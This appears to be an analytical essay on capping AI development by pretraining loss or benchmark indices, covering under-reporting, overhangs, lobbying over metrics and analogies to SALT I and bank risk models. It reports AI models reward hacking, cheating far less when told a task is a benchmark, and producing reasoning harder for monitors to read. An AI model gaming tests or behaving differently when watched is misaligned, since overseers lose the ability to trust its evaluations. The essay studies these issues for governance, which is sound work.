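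The loss figures rest on little held-out data, as OpenAI admits. Mowshowitz also reports a worry that the graph doesn't correct for the new way of splitting text into tokens that OpenAI adopted with GPT-4o. That change could hide some real improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it can't explain why GPT-4o and o3 differ, since both came after it.

Mowshowitz concludes from the graph that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as an exception. The timing supports him. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the speed-up in the public index to April 2024, at the start of a year and a half in which OpenAI's loss was almost flat. A law paper, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), had already defined that frontier as the level of capability developers can reach by scaling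 up pretraining alone. It warned that progress beyond it would make regulation more diffuse and complicated.

The relationship between loss and capability has also shifted in the opposite direction. 机器之心 cites METR's estimate that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since early 2026, while the capabilities index has shown no speed-up of that size. Nobody can calculate from these figures how many points of capability a given limit on loss would hold back. A limit set in 2024 would have missed most of what followed. A limit of 0.85 set at the start of 2026 would have ruled out GPT-5.5 and all of OpenAI's later flagship models, and might have restrained the company considerably.

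### How fast models improve when loss stays fixed

The pairs Kaplan chose suit his argument, and several come from the period when developers were discovering how to build reasoning models, a discovery they can make only once. To find the typical rate, Ivanov took every reasoning model that was free to download, had a score on the public index and had a known pretrained base, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which didn't fit on his machine. This gave him 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training).

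Ivanov measured the loss of each base model on text and code that had appeared after all the models' training data, and corrected for differences in how they split text into tokens. He then fitted an equation of the form

$$\text{ECI} = a + b \times \text{loss} + d \times \text{release date}$$

The coefficient *d* is the number of points per year by which newer models beat older ones with the same loss. He estimated it at 6.9, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The equation accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Over the same period the best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year, so the gain at fixed loss was 52% of the overall trend (interval 35% to 75%).

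If the same ratio held for the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Over two years, a capped developer would gain about 14 points instead of 27. Ivanov doesn't see this as an argument against a cap, since half speed may be better than full speed and might even be about right.

Ivanov's result also answers the complaint that OpenAI's graph exaggerates recent improvement by measuring loss on code, which developers now train on more heavily. He tried code, web pages and a miscellaneous mixture, and the choice made little difference. The ratio could change more when he restricted the data more severely, for instance to models from one company, but 52% stayed within the error bars of every version he tried.

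He doubts whether the estimate transfers, though, and the model with *t* and *u* suggests why. No developer was under a cap when these 19 models came out, so each was free to choose how much to spend on pretraining and how much on RL. The 6.9 points therefore measure progress before a cap had shifted any effort, and "at most halve" holds only if a cap would shift little. If pretraining and RL are substitutes, developers under a cap would put more money and computing power into RL, raising the rate above 6.9. The rate would fall if they are complements, because RL would get less and less out of the same base model.

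The frontier companies' records suggest faster gains than Ivanov's estimate. The gain from GPT-4o to o3 was 22 points in 11 months, and the Sonnet models gained 10.5 points in eight, both with essentially no change in loss. AECI is a different scale, so the rates don't compare exactly, but the gap between them is too large for that to matter much. But every model in Ivanov's sample already used reasoning, so his estimate leaves out the jump when reasoning was introduced. For a cap that starts now, his estimate may be the better guide, unless somebody finds another technique as powerful.

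Another uncertainty is that developers of downloadable models can train on the answers of stronger closed models, so part of the 6.9 points may come from the work of companies ahead of them. A leader has no stronger model to train on, and followers would also benefit less from this training if all the leading companies stopped at the same loss.

### Would a cap lead to more dangerous training?

Untracked gains make a cap weaker than it looks, and Kaplan argues that they could also make it harmful. A developer that can't improve its pretrained model would take a smaller, cheaper one and train it much more with RL. It might even move ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage, where the limit wouldn't count it.

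RL takes place in training environments, which are sets of tasks with rules for rewarding the model. If the rules have a loophole, more intensive training encourages more reward hacking. Anthropic runs thousands of these environments, and Kaplan says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents in which models misbehaved. Pretraining has a simpler goal, which leaves less room for such errors. In Anthropic's experience, stronger pretrained models have also generalised better from alignment training.

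He cites as evidence the scores from an automated audit of four Claude models that went through later training at about the same time. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour.

| Model | Misalignment score |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The scores improve as the pretrained models get larger and stronger. Kaplan calls this preliminary, and the evidence is thin because it comes from four models from one company that differ in much besides size. More importantly, nobody varied the amount of RL. The comparison suggests that a stronger base model helps, but the claim about a cap is that more RL on a weaker base does harm. Testing that claim would mean training copies of one base model with different amounts of RL and auditing them all.

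Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to treat the audit as a test, as Kaplan acknowledges. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, placed the model in an environment designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment in a single environment, which the experimenter picked as likely to give a clear result. Even so, a model that behaves so much better when it expects a test could easily get a flattering score on an audit.

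Anthropic has looked for this problem inside its models. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic introduced together with Fable 5.2, investigators found that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction. Without that information, nobody can subtract the effect of awareness from the 2.67. The fall from Haiku to Opus doesn't depend on Fable's score, though awareness of testing may have made Opus look better too.

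Even if Kaplan is right that RL is the riskier stage, a cap could reduce total risk, because it removes some pretraining as well as adding some RL. In the example with substitutes, the cap cut tracked effort by one unit and added half a unit of untracked effort. If untracked effort is *k* times as dangerous per unit, the cap raises total risk only when *k* is more than 2, or in general more than 1/*c*, where *c* is the untracked effort added per unit of tracked effort cut. With complements, the cap lowers risk whatever *k* is, because it reduces both kinds of effort. Kaplan's argument therefore holds only if RL is much more dangerous than pretraining or effort moves very easily between them, and his figures don't establish either.

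Pachocki worries about pretraining for the opposite reason, because models with a lower loss can do more reasoning that no monitor can read. Kaplan accepts much of this. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought became somewhat harder to read, and Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. But Kaplan replies that developers can build better monitors from the same stronger pretrained models, and he thinks restricting pretraining but not RL is the greater risk. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a measurement that directly compares the two risks.

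Larsen and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project two days before Kaplan's post, considered a simple version of the proposal in which developers don't train any model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They accept that this limit misses a great deal. They think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could most likely build still smarter systems despite the limit. A lasting slowdown would therefore have to restrict other things too.

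They think this makes the cap incomplete but not bad. A first standard that developers keep could be added to later. The main risk they see is that an incomplete standard could crowd out better measures, because governments and companies might feel that they had already dealt with the problem. They think the benefit of having any real standard most likely outweighs this risk.

That is a good answer to the complaint that loss misses half of progress, but a weaker one to Kaplan's claim that the missing half would become more dangerous. Kaplan would still keep loss as an early warning, and would also track capability after all training, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The two sides disagree mainly about whether to adopt a limit on loss before these other measures are ready.

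### Progress that nobody uses yet

A developer under a cap can also keep looking for better ways to train. Lorica notes that Anthropic raised this as a separate problem with a limit on pretraining. The developer tests new methods in small experiments and keeps the ones that work, but never trains a model that crosses the limit. Its published loss and scores stay the same because it hasn't yet trained a stronger model. Larsen and colleagues call the accumulated improvement an overhang.

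A rough calculation shows how large the unrecorded gains could get. Suppose that OpenAI stops at 0.732 for six months and its methods keep improving at the recent rate of 0.156 a year. When the limit lifts, it could train a model with a loss of about 0.65, skipping the range from 0.70 to 0.68 in which Pachocki wanted everyone to be careful. That rate is probably too high, because Pachocki credits most of the 2026 acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing power, and researchers learn less about a method if they can't try it at full scale. At half the rate, OpenAI would still reach about 0.69.

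The overhang also makes the pause fragile. A rival could steal the methods, or an employee could leak them. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, expects that China would steal them and that this would probably end the pause at once. A company could also break the agreement itself and quickly catch up to where it would have been without the pause, so the reward for breaking the agreement grows the longer it lasts.

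Larsen and colleagues consider this overhang a serious drawback but note that almost every way of slowing AI has a version of it. If companies move chips from capabilities research to safety research, they can move them back. If a rule delays the use of finished models, companies can use those models as soon as the delay ends. An overhang makes a pause harmful only if the harm from faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the extra time, and developers may never use all their saved gains at once. Pachocki's successive limits could help, because a developer that has to stop at 0.70 and again at 0.67 can't put all its saved gains into a single training run.

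A cap on loss lets RL continue, which weakens the cap but also makes its overhang smaller. Developers can put some of their new ideas to use during the cap, so fewer unused ideas build up than under a cap on all capabilities. To reduce the overhang further, Larsen and colleagues would restrict research on pretraining methods as well as the training runs. The research restriction would be much harder to check, because a new method may exist only as a few small experiments and some researchers' notes.

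Stein-Perlman would rather cap computing power than capability. A limit on the computing power used in a single training run, the most obvious version, would also miss some gains. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without crossing that threshold in a single run, because better methods now account for most of the improvement. But he also says that computing power may still be the most important resource for AI research, since experiments and RL use so much of it. A limit on all of a company's research computing would leave it fewer ways to shift its effort to work the limit doesn't cover.

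### SALT I and the number of warheads

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a limit with a similar gap in May 1972, when they signed the Interim Agreement, one of the two SALT I accords. It covered launchers, the silos and submarine tubes that missiles are fired from. For five years, it froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and limited the number on submarines, but it did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry.

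Both countries could therefore add warheads without adding launchers. The US Air Force put 550 Minuteman III missiles, with three warheads each, into silos that had held single-warhead missiles. The Navy fitted 496 submarine tubes with Poseidon missiles, which carried about ten warheads each. Together these missiles carried more than 6,000 warheads but counted as 1,046 launchers under the agreement. The Soviet Union first tested missiles of this type in 1973 and was deploying them by the middle of the decade.

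The freeze didn't cause all of this. The United States had begun deploying multiple warheads in 1970, partly to get past Soviet missile defences, and would surely have continued without an agreement. But the freeze made extra warheads the main way left to enlarge a missile force. It also forced the Soviet Union, which had been building new silos quickly, to stop.

Each side had also proposed restrictions on multiple warheads in 1970, but neither would accept the other's. The US proposal would have banned testing and deployment and required inspections on Soviet territory. The Soviet proposal would have banned production and deployment but allowed testing. Satellites could count silos and submarines but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone, so the two governments limited what they could verify. Henry Kissinger, who as national security adviser had negotiated with Soviet leaders through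 a private channel, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder a few years earlier about a world of multiple warheads.

SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979 but never ratified, would have limited the number of missiles with multiple warheads. They did not agree to a ceiling on warheads, or to the inspections needed to check it, until START I in 1991. By then each side had thousands more warheads than in 1972.

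## Reporting less capability than a model has

A developer that has agreed to cap its benchmark lead could keep building the same models and publish less evidence of what they can do. Outsiders can test a released model themselves, but the developer decides whether to test an internal one, how much effort to put into the tests and which results to publish. American satellites could count Soviet silos whatever the Soviet government reported, but outsiders have no comparable way to check an AI company's internal models.

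### Six ways to under-report

Most forms of under-reporting don't involve lying. The table checks six forms against the sample promise, which bars a developer from releasing a model until a rival has released one with an ECI at least as high.

| What the developer does | Does this breach the sample promise? |
| --- | --- |
| Doesn't run a test | Probably not, because there is no score to compare |
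| Runs the test with little elicitation | No, because the promise doesn't mention effort |
| Reports a weaker configuration | Unclear, because "model" could mean the product or the network behind it |
| Reports only on released models | No, because the promise covers only releases |
| Publishes late | Probably not on release day, though a later score could reveal a breach |
| States a false score | Yes on any reasonable reading, if the true score was over the limit |

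A model with fewer than four usable scores has no ECI, and the sample promise doesn't specify what happens in that case. Epoch AI or anyone else could run the missing tests after the release, but the model would already be on sale. The drafters could close this gap by forbidding the release of any model without an ECI.

Low elicitation is harder to rule out, because an AI agent's score depends on the instructions, tools and computing time that testers give it, and there is no natural level for these. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* forecast that at the start of 2026, agents would score 54% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 87% with optimised tools and prompts. A developer could publish the lower kind of figure and truthfully describe how it tested the model. It might also have an honest reason for doing so, since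 elicitation takes time and money, and users often find better methods after a release.

Anthropic's models show how much the configuration can matter. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same network with different safeguards. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public and offers Mythos 5 only by invitation. When Fable 5's safeguards detect a hacking task, they pass it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks, while Mythos 5 scored far higher. Anthropic reported both results. Under a cap on hacking ability, a developer could report only the lower one, which would accurately describe what customers get but not what its own staff could do with the safeguards off.

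A promise about development would cover more than the sample promise does. In a proposal for common limits that Davidmanheim quotes, OpenAI calls for "a first limit on development", which would apply even to a model kept internal. Even then, a developer could gain time by publishing late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model, a short model card, about three weeks later. At its recent pace, the frontier advances a little under one ECI point in that time. A commitment with no publication deadline would have permitted the delay, though Google wasn't trying to stay under a cap.

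Making false statements is the riskiest of the six ways for a developer to under-report, so it has good reason to prefer one of the other five. A commitment presupposes honesty even if it doesn't mention it, and the law may also apply. California's SB 53 forbids large frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their own published safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

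### When silence suggests a strong model

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published versions of an argument for why companies might disclose unflattering facts without being forced to. Suppose each seller knows the quality of its goods, on a scale from 0 to 100, and can prove it for free or stay silent, but can't lie. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would assume an average quality of 50, so a seller at 70 would do better to prove it. Once everyone above 50 has done this, buyers assume the silent sellers average 25, so a seller at 40 discloses too. This continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain from disclosing, and buyers treat silence as a sign of low quality.

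Under a ceiling, developers want to look weak, so the argument applies in reverse. Suppose each developer's best model is equally likely to score anywhere from 140 to 170, and outsiders put more pressure on developers they think are more capable. If everyone stays silent, outsiders assume an average score of 155, so a developer at 145 publishes its score to show that it is weaker than that. Once everyone below 155 has published, outsiders assume the silent developers average 162.5, so a developer at 160 publishes too. Eventually only the strongest developer stays silent, and outsiders take silence as a sign of high capability.

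This argument applies to a capability cap only if somebody verifies the elicitation. If it did apply, the cap would need little enforcement, because any developer under the limit would hurry to prove it and outsiders could presume that the rest were over it. Grossman and Milgrom's sellers can prove their quality, but a low test score doesn't prove low ability. A developer whose model is capable of 165 might put little effort into elicitation and publish the same score as a developer who tried hard with a model capable of 145. Outsiders can then infer little from silence, since a developer over the limit can publish a low score instead of staying silent.

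It also assumes that outsiders know the developer has a result. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985 what happens when they don't. Suppose, in the same example, that three quarters of developers have run the test and that nobody outside can tell which. Even if published scores are reliable, developers above 160 can now stay silent safely. Out of 100 developers:

| Group | Number | Average score | Publishes? |
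| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tested, below 160 | 50 | 150 | Yes |
| Tested, above 160 | 25 | 165 | No |
| Untested | 25 | 155 | No, because it has no result |

The 50 silent developers average 160, so that is what outsiders assume about each of them. A developer that knows it is at 158 gains by publishing, and one that knows it is at 163 gains by staying silent. More generally, if a share *p* of developers has run the test, they publish up to a point that lies this fraction of the way up the range:

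$$t = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1 - p}}{p}$$

With *p* at 0.75, the fraction is two thirds, which gives 160. With *p* at 0.96, it is five sixths, which gives 165. So even if only one developer in 25 really has no result, a sixth of those with a result can pass as having none.

This makes silence hard for an adjudicator to interpret. If the cap were 160, two thirds of the silent developers in the table would be over it, including untested ones that happened to be strong. An adjudicator who treated all silence as a breach would wrongly find the other third in breach, while one who ignored silence would miss every concealed breach.

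In Dye's model, chance determines who has information, but an AI developer can choose not to run a test whose result it would rather not know. It can then truthfully say it has no score, and its employees have none to leak. Requiring developers to run a specified test by a set date would remove this excuse, because a missing result would itself be a breach.

Developers also stay silent for reasons unrelated to a cap. One is that publishing can hurt them competitively, as Pachocki acknowledged when he published OpenAI's losses. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some of the information behind its safety work is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training, and some could help malicious actors. Another accounting scholar, Robert Verrecchia, showed in 1983 that this kind of harm also stops the chain of disclosures early. Suppose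 that publishing a score hurts a developer as much as having outsiders think it three points stronger. In the same range, developers below 164 publish and those above it don't, even if outsiders know that all of them have run the test.

The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic looks a little like the start of such a chain. Anthropic published its losses 12 days after OpenAI, and 机器之心 reports that some people then called on Google to do the same. If Google doesn't, outsiders may wonder why. But no cap was in force, so neither company was proving it had kept a promise. Google could also decline to publish just to protect its trade secrets.

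### Who loses from a bad score?

Kaplan argues that the temptation to publish a misleading figure depends on the metric. As 机器之心 summarises the argument, neither customers nor employees care about pretraining loss, so reporting a worse figure does the developer almost no harm. A composite index such as the ECI, by contrast, measures the finished model on tasks similar to those customers pay for. A developer that wanted a low score would have to sell a worse product or misreport the result, and auditors would have a better chance of catching the misreporting.

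In the earlier comparison of costs, *g*, the cost of gaming, is therefore close to zero for loss and substantial for a composite index.

Kaplan is mostly right about loss, although making the measurement less accurate would slightly hurt the developer. Developers use loss to forecast how strong a model will be, so a less accurate measurement would make those forecasts worse. A developer could avoid this by keeping one figure for its researchers and publishing another, but the researchers could then reveal the difference.

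A developer can under-report without selling a worse product or lying, the two options he gives for the composite index. It can sell the full product and publish a truthful score from a test it put little effort into. Lost sales might not deter it, because customers can try the product on their own work and may never look at the published score. For a model on sale, the better protection is that Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis and the developer's competitors can run their own tests, and the developer's score would soon look unusually low beside theirs.

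That protection is weaker for AECI, because outsiders can't rerun Anthropic's internal benchmarks. So the cost argument is stronger for an index that independent testers can compute than for AECI, which Kaplan used in his post.

Auditors could help with a limit on loss as well as with a composite index. Larsen and colleagues think that such a limit would require either good faith or technically competent auditors, who could read the training code and data and run extra training to bring out abilities that a company had hidden. They expect auditors to notice blatant gaming but admit that it might sometimes be unclear whether a change to the training method counted as gaming. Auditors of index scores would have similar difficulty deciding how much elicitation is enough.

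### Internal models have no customers

Internal models are the natural test of Kaplan's argument, because a developer can't lose sales on a model it doesn't sell. Anthropic's own figures show how much of its capability would be left out by a promise that covers only released models. Fable 5.2 was Anthropic's best released model when Kaplan published the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Difference from Fable 5.2 |
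| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 | −3.6 |
| Internal, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 | +2.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (best released model) | 0.237 | 179.4 | 0 |
| Internal, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 | +6.9 |

The September internal model was already stronger than Fable 5.2. By November the gap had grown to 6.9 points, which is larger than the gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Kaplan confirms that the November model is the strongest one Anthropic uses internally.

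The choice of model also changes Anthropic's apparent lead over OpenAI, whose GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. Fable 5.2 scored three points higher, and the internal model almost ten points higher. Both figures overstate Anthropic's lead because its models had more favourable test settings. Anthropic also has no index score for OpenAI's unreleased model, so nobody can tell from these scores which company was ahead.

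If Anthropic had been under a cap that covered internal models, it would have had little commercial reason to publish a high score for the November model. A weaker model would have hurt the company by giving its researchers a worse tool. But the researchers learn how useful a model is by working with it, so Anthropic could have skipped the AECI tests, or run them with little effort, without making the model less useful to them.

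The case of another unreleased model suggests that a composite score can be low even when nobody is trying to lower it. In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, its strongest line of models, and that it did not plan to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the disclosure, that Anthropic found Model 2 noticeably better for internal work, but that it was only 1.5 points ahead on AECI, about a month of progress. He also describes a big jump from Mythos Preview's 54.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers.

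Mowshowitz guesses that the 1.5 points understate the difference because Anthropic didn't bother to give Model 2 a range of general skills that its purpose didn't require. This is an outsider's guess, and part of the discrepancy may be noise in the index, but the explanation is plausible. Developers refine a product for many kinds of customer, which raises its score on an index built from many kinds of test. A model for speeding up AI research doesn't need that refinement. If Anthropic skipped it for Model 2, the composite index was least informative about the kind of model that most worries supporters of restraint.

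Kaplan's other deterrent, the risk that auditors will catch a lie, could still work for internal models if auditors have access to them. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Without such access, outsiders would learn about internal models only when the company chose to tell them.

Anthropic published all three internal scores itself, even though they showed that its best model was well ahead of anything it sold. That counts against the idea that it habitually hides its capabilities. But it had no cap to stay under, and the scores helped Kaplan's case that developers should track capability after all training. Anthropic also published the scores late. When the September score appeared on 4 December, it already had a model 4.5 points stronger.

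### Choosing which results become public

The best evidence that AI developers choose which results to report comes from Chatbot Arena, where they have the opposite incentive, to make their models look more capable. People on the site compare anonymous answers, and a high rank is good publicity. Singh, Nan and colleagues studied about two million of these comparisons in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

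"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that Chatbot Arena let some developers test several private versions of a model and publish only the score they preferred. To count the private versions, the researchers collected random comparisons from January to March 2025 and worked out who had made the anonymous models. Meta had 27 before it released its Llama 4 models, plus 16 on the Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10, and the researchers found none from academic laboratories.

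The researchers then tested how much a developer could gain by choosing which score to publish. They submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the Arena they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so a gap of that size is normal chance variation. A developer free to publish one score and withdraw the other could keep the higher one. Two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

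Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect of testing more versions, but their paper gives inconsistent figures for the gain, with about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Testing more versions certainly produces a gain, but its size is unclear. The experiments with real models are better evidence, though they involved only two pairs.

Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes with the companies the paper criticises. They disclosed this, and explained that they began the study after noticing that the Arena showed one of their models to voters less often than rival models. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis, but not that developers could test models privately before release. Developers can also have innocent reasons for private testing, because they often finish with several candidates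 and have to pick one.

Under a ceiling, a developer that could choose which score to publish would publish its lowest. The Arena's private tests show that the conditions for this exist. Large developers run many versions of a model through the same test, outsiders don't normally see the discarded results, and the published score can be genuine. The study can't show whether developers would use this freedom to look weaker. Singh and colleagues recommended that the Arena publish every score permanently and limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. Publishing every score would work equally well against a developer that wanted a low one.

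### Banks that estimated their own risk

Some banks, for example, have understated their borrowers' risk of default because a rule rewarded them for it. Regulators require a bank to fund part of each loan with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders bear the first losses if borrowers don't repay. Capital is expensive, so banks generally want to hold less of it. Under international rules that Germany adopted in 2007, a bank could get permission to use its own estimate of how likely each borrower was to default, and a lower estimate reduced the capital it was required to hold.

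Under the standard formula, a bank making a typical €1 million loan to a company needed about €92,000 of capital if it estimated a 2% chance of default within a year, and about €74,000 if it estimated 1%. Lowering the estimate by one percentage point therefore cut the required capital by about a fifth. Supervisors had to approve the bank's method, but the method produced thousands of estimates, each involving some judgment.

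In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) used records of individual German loans to study how banks responded to such regulation. Banks moved to the new system in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the new rules with loans still under the old ones. They concluded that banks systematically under-reported risk, and that banks with more to gain did so more. The 2014 version of the paper puts the shortfall at 0.5 to 1 percentage point. If a bank estimated that 1% of a group of borrowers would default, the true figure was more like 1.5% or 2%.

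The financial crisis began soon after the change, so an honest bank could easily have underestimated defaults in those years, but that wouldn't explain why the shortfall was larger at banks that gained more from it. The researchers also found that loans made under the new system had higher default and interest rates, although the banks assigned them lower risk for regulatory purposes. The higher interest rates suggest that the banks knew the loans were risky and charged borrowers accordingly, while reporting less risk to regulators.

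AI developers might reveal their beliefs in a similar way. If a company reports a small gain for a new internal model but reorganises its research around that model, it probably thinks the gain is larger than the score suggests. Someone with access to staffing plans and computing budgets could look for this mismatch without running any benchmarks.

An AI developer could under-report as much as the German banks did and leave far less evidence. Banks make thousands of loans, and each one eventually defaults or doesn't, so researchers can check the banks' estimates against what happened. A frontier developer finishes a few important models a year, and no later event reveals how capable an internal model was.

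In a brief for the Cato Institute, Behn, Haselmann and Vig argued that simpler and more transparent rules would do more for financial stability. A score that anyone can recompute is simpler and more transparent than a developer's private assessment of its own models. Simplicity isn't enough, though, because British banks found a way round the corset, which was a simple rule about deposits.

### No proven case among AI developers

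No AI developer appears to have been caught under-reporting a model's capability to keep a restraint commitment. This is weak evidence of honesty, because benchmark-based caps are still only proposals and developers have had few occasions to under-report. The developers in the Arena study wanted high scores, and the German banks were obeying a law on capital, so neither case shows what an AI company would do under a voluntary cap.

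For now, most commercial incentives favour making models look strong. Anthropic published its internal scores while it was preparing a share offering, when evidence of a stronger unreleased model could help attract investors. A binding cap would give it a reason to withhold the next such score, but investors would still want to know about the model. Anthropic would have to decide how much to disclose in its prospectus, which an adjudicator could also read.

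## Influence over which benchmarks count

A developer can also try to change which scores the commitment uses, without changing its models or their scores. Suppose two labs have agreed that whichever leads must hold back its next model. Lab A scores 80 in coding and 60 in science, and Lab B scores 70 in coding and 72 in science.

| Weight on coding | Lab A | Lab B | Who must hold back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
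| 50% | 70 | 71 | Lab B |
| 60% | 72 | 70.8 | Lab A |

The lead switches from one developer to another when coding counts for six elevenths of the total, or about 54.5%. Nothing about the models makes 50% a more correct weight than 60%, so whoever sets the weights decides which developer must hold back.

Epoch AI's index has no percentages like these, but the choice of benchmarks has a similar effect. If the labs scored as above on 20 benchmarks, ten in each field, Lab B would lead on a plain average. Either adding three coding benchmarks or dropping two science benchmarks would put Lab A in front. Epoch AI fits a formula instead of taking an average, but a field with more benchmarks still has more influence on a model's estimated capability.

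If an agreement restrains whichever lab leads on benchmarks, Lab A, which is strongest in coding, would argue for more weight on science, and Lab B, which is strongest in science, would argue for more weight on coding. An adjudicator could point out that each lab promotes its strength to customers. The labs would still have reason to lobby, because a few weeks without a new model could cost a lab a great deal of revenue, while sending someone to the committee that picks the tests costs very little.

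The economist George Stigler described this kind of influence in 1971, in what became the standard theory of regulatory capture. He argued that industries often seek regulation and shape it to their advantage. A rule may benefit a few firms that follow every detail, while the millions of people it harms each lose too little to notice. Stigler tested his theory partly on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where many farmers used them, and lighter ones where trucks competed more directly with the railways. A limit on AI models is open to the same pressure, and its drafters also depend on the developers for most of the technical knowledge. Stigler's theory helps predict who will lobby, but it can't show that the metric they lobby for is bad.

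### What OpenAI and Anthropic would gain

OpenAI would base common limits on perplexity, while Anthropic wants a broader set of metrics that includes composite scores measured after all training. Mowshowitz complained on 30 November that Anthropic had "failed to even name a concrete alternative metric", and Kaplan proposed the broader set four days later. The choice of metric could gain some official standing, because Sam Altman presented the discussion of perplexity as a way to further the White House accord, under which AI companies agreed to establish safety standards.

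The published figures don't fit the simplest kind of lobbying, in which each company would favour the metric that held back the other.

| Possible rule | OpenAI's position | Anthropic's position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss must stay above 0.70 on OpenAI's test data | Close to the limit, with an internal model at 0.732 | Unknown, because it measured its losses on other data |
| No lead on Epoch AI's public index | Ahead in early September, by two points | Behind |
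| No lead on AECI | Behind in November, by three points | Ahead |

OpenAI has proposed a metric that could soon restrain its own models. Anthropic wants to include composite scores, and it leads on AECI, the composite it computes itself, so a relative cap on AECI would have restrained Anthropic first.

Both companies may have less obvious interests. OpenAI pioneered reasoning models, and a limit on loss would let it keep improving them through reinforcement learning. Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model until January. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, guesses that this run will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations and produce a model bigger than Fable. A limit on loss agreed in December could have stopped that run, whereas a bundle of measures would probably take much longer to negotiate. If the bundle's composite were AECI, Anthropic would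 also control most of the tests used to judge it.

Even the text used to measure loss could favour one side. OpenAI used its own code, and if its models had trained on similar code, they would predict the test text unusually well and reach the limit sooner than a rival's equally capable model. This would put the company that supplied the test at a disadvantage, which is the reverse of the usual worry. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could quite easily build a shared dataset for all the frontier developers.

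Someone also has to decide how the measures in a bundle combine. Suppose there are four measures, each with its own limit, and a model exceeds three of them. The developer must stop if exceeding any limit is enough, but may carry on if the model has to exceed all four. Adding a fifth measure makes the first rule stricter and the second looser, so a developer could lobby for more measures under either rule and sound equally cautious.

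### What outsiders said about perplexity

People who don't work for either company mostly thought perplexity was useful but incomplete. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it "a natural metric to track and create limits around" and hoped other companies would publish theirs. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, wasn't sure it was the right metric for slowing development. Tenobrus still thought it was much better than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

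机器之心 quotes a similar view from Elvis Saravia, a co-founder of the AI education company DAIR.AI, who welcomed both companies' figures but warned that loss doesn't capture gains from large-scale reinforcement learning. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might come from how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out. Lorica would give at least as much attention to how much model-building work AI does, and to whether people are getting better at monitoring it.

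Larsen and colleagues support a limit on loss if a reasonable third party administers it, although they prefer other ways of slowing down. They consider it harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it at least involves a concrete number. The outsiders largely agree with Kaplan that loss misses a lot, but several still favour using it.

A company's motive matters most when nobody else can check its argument. Others can check Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o with o3, because it uses losses that OpenAI published, and Epoch AI's public index shows a similar gap between models with nearly the same loss. His employer's interests don't affect whether the comparison is right. He also lists ways to make loss look worse without hurting the finished model, such as changing how quickly training updates shrink near the end of pretraining, or measuring loss on text formatted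 differently from the training data. Another lab could test these on a small model.

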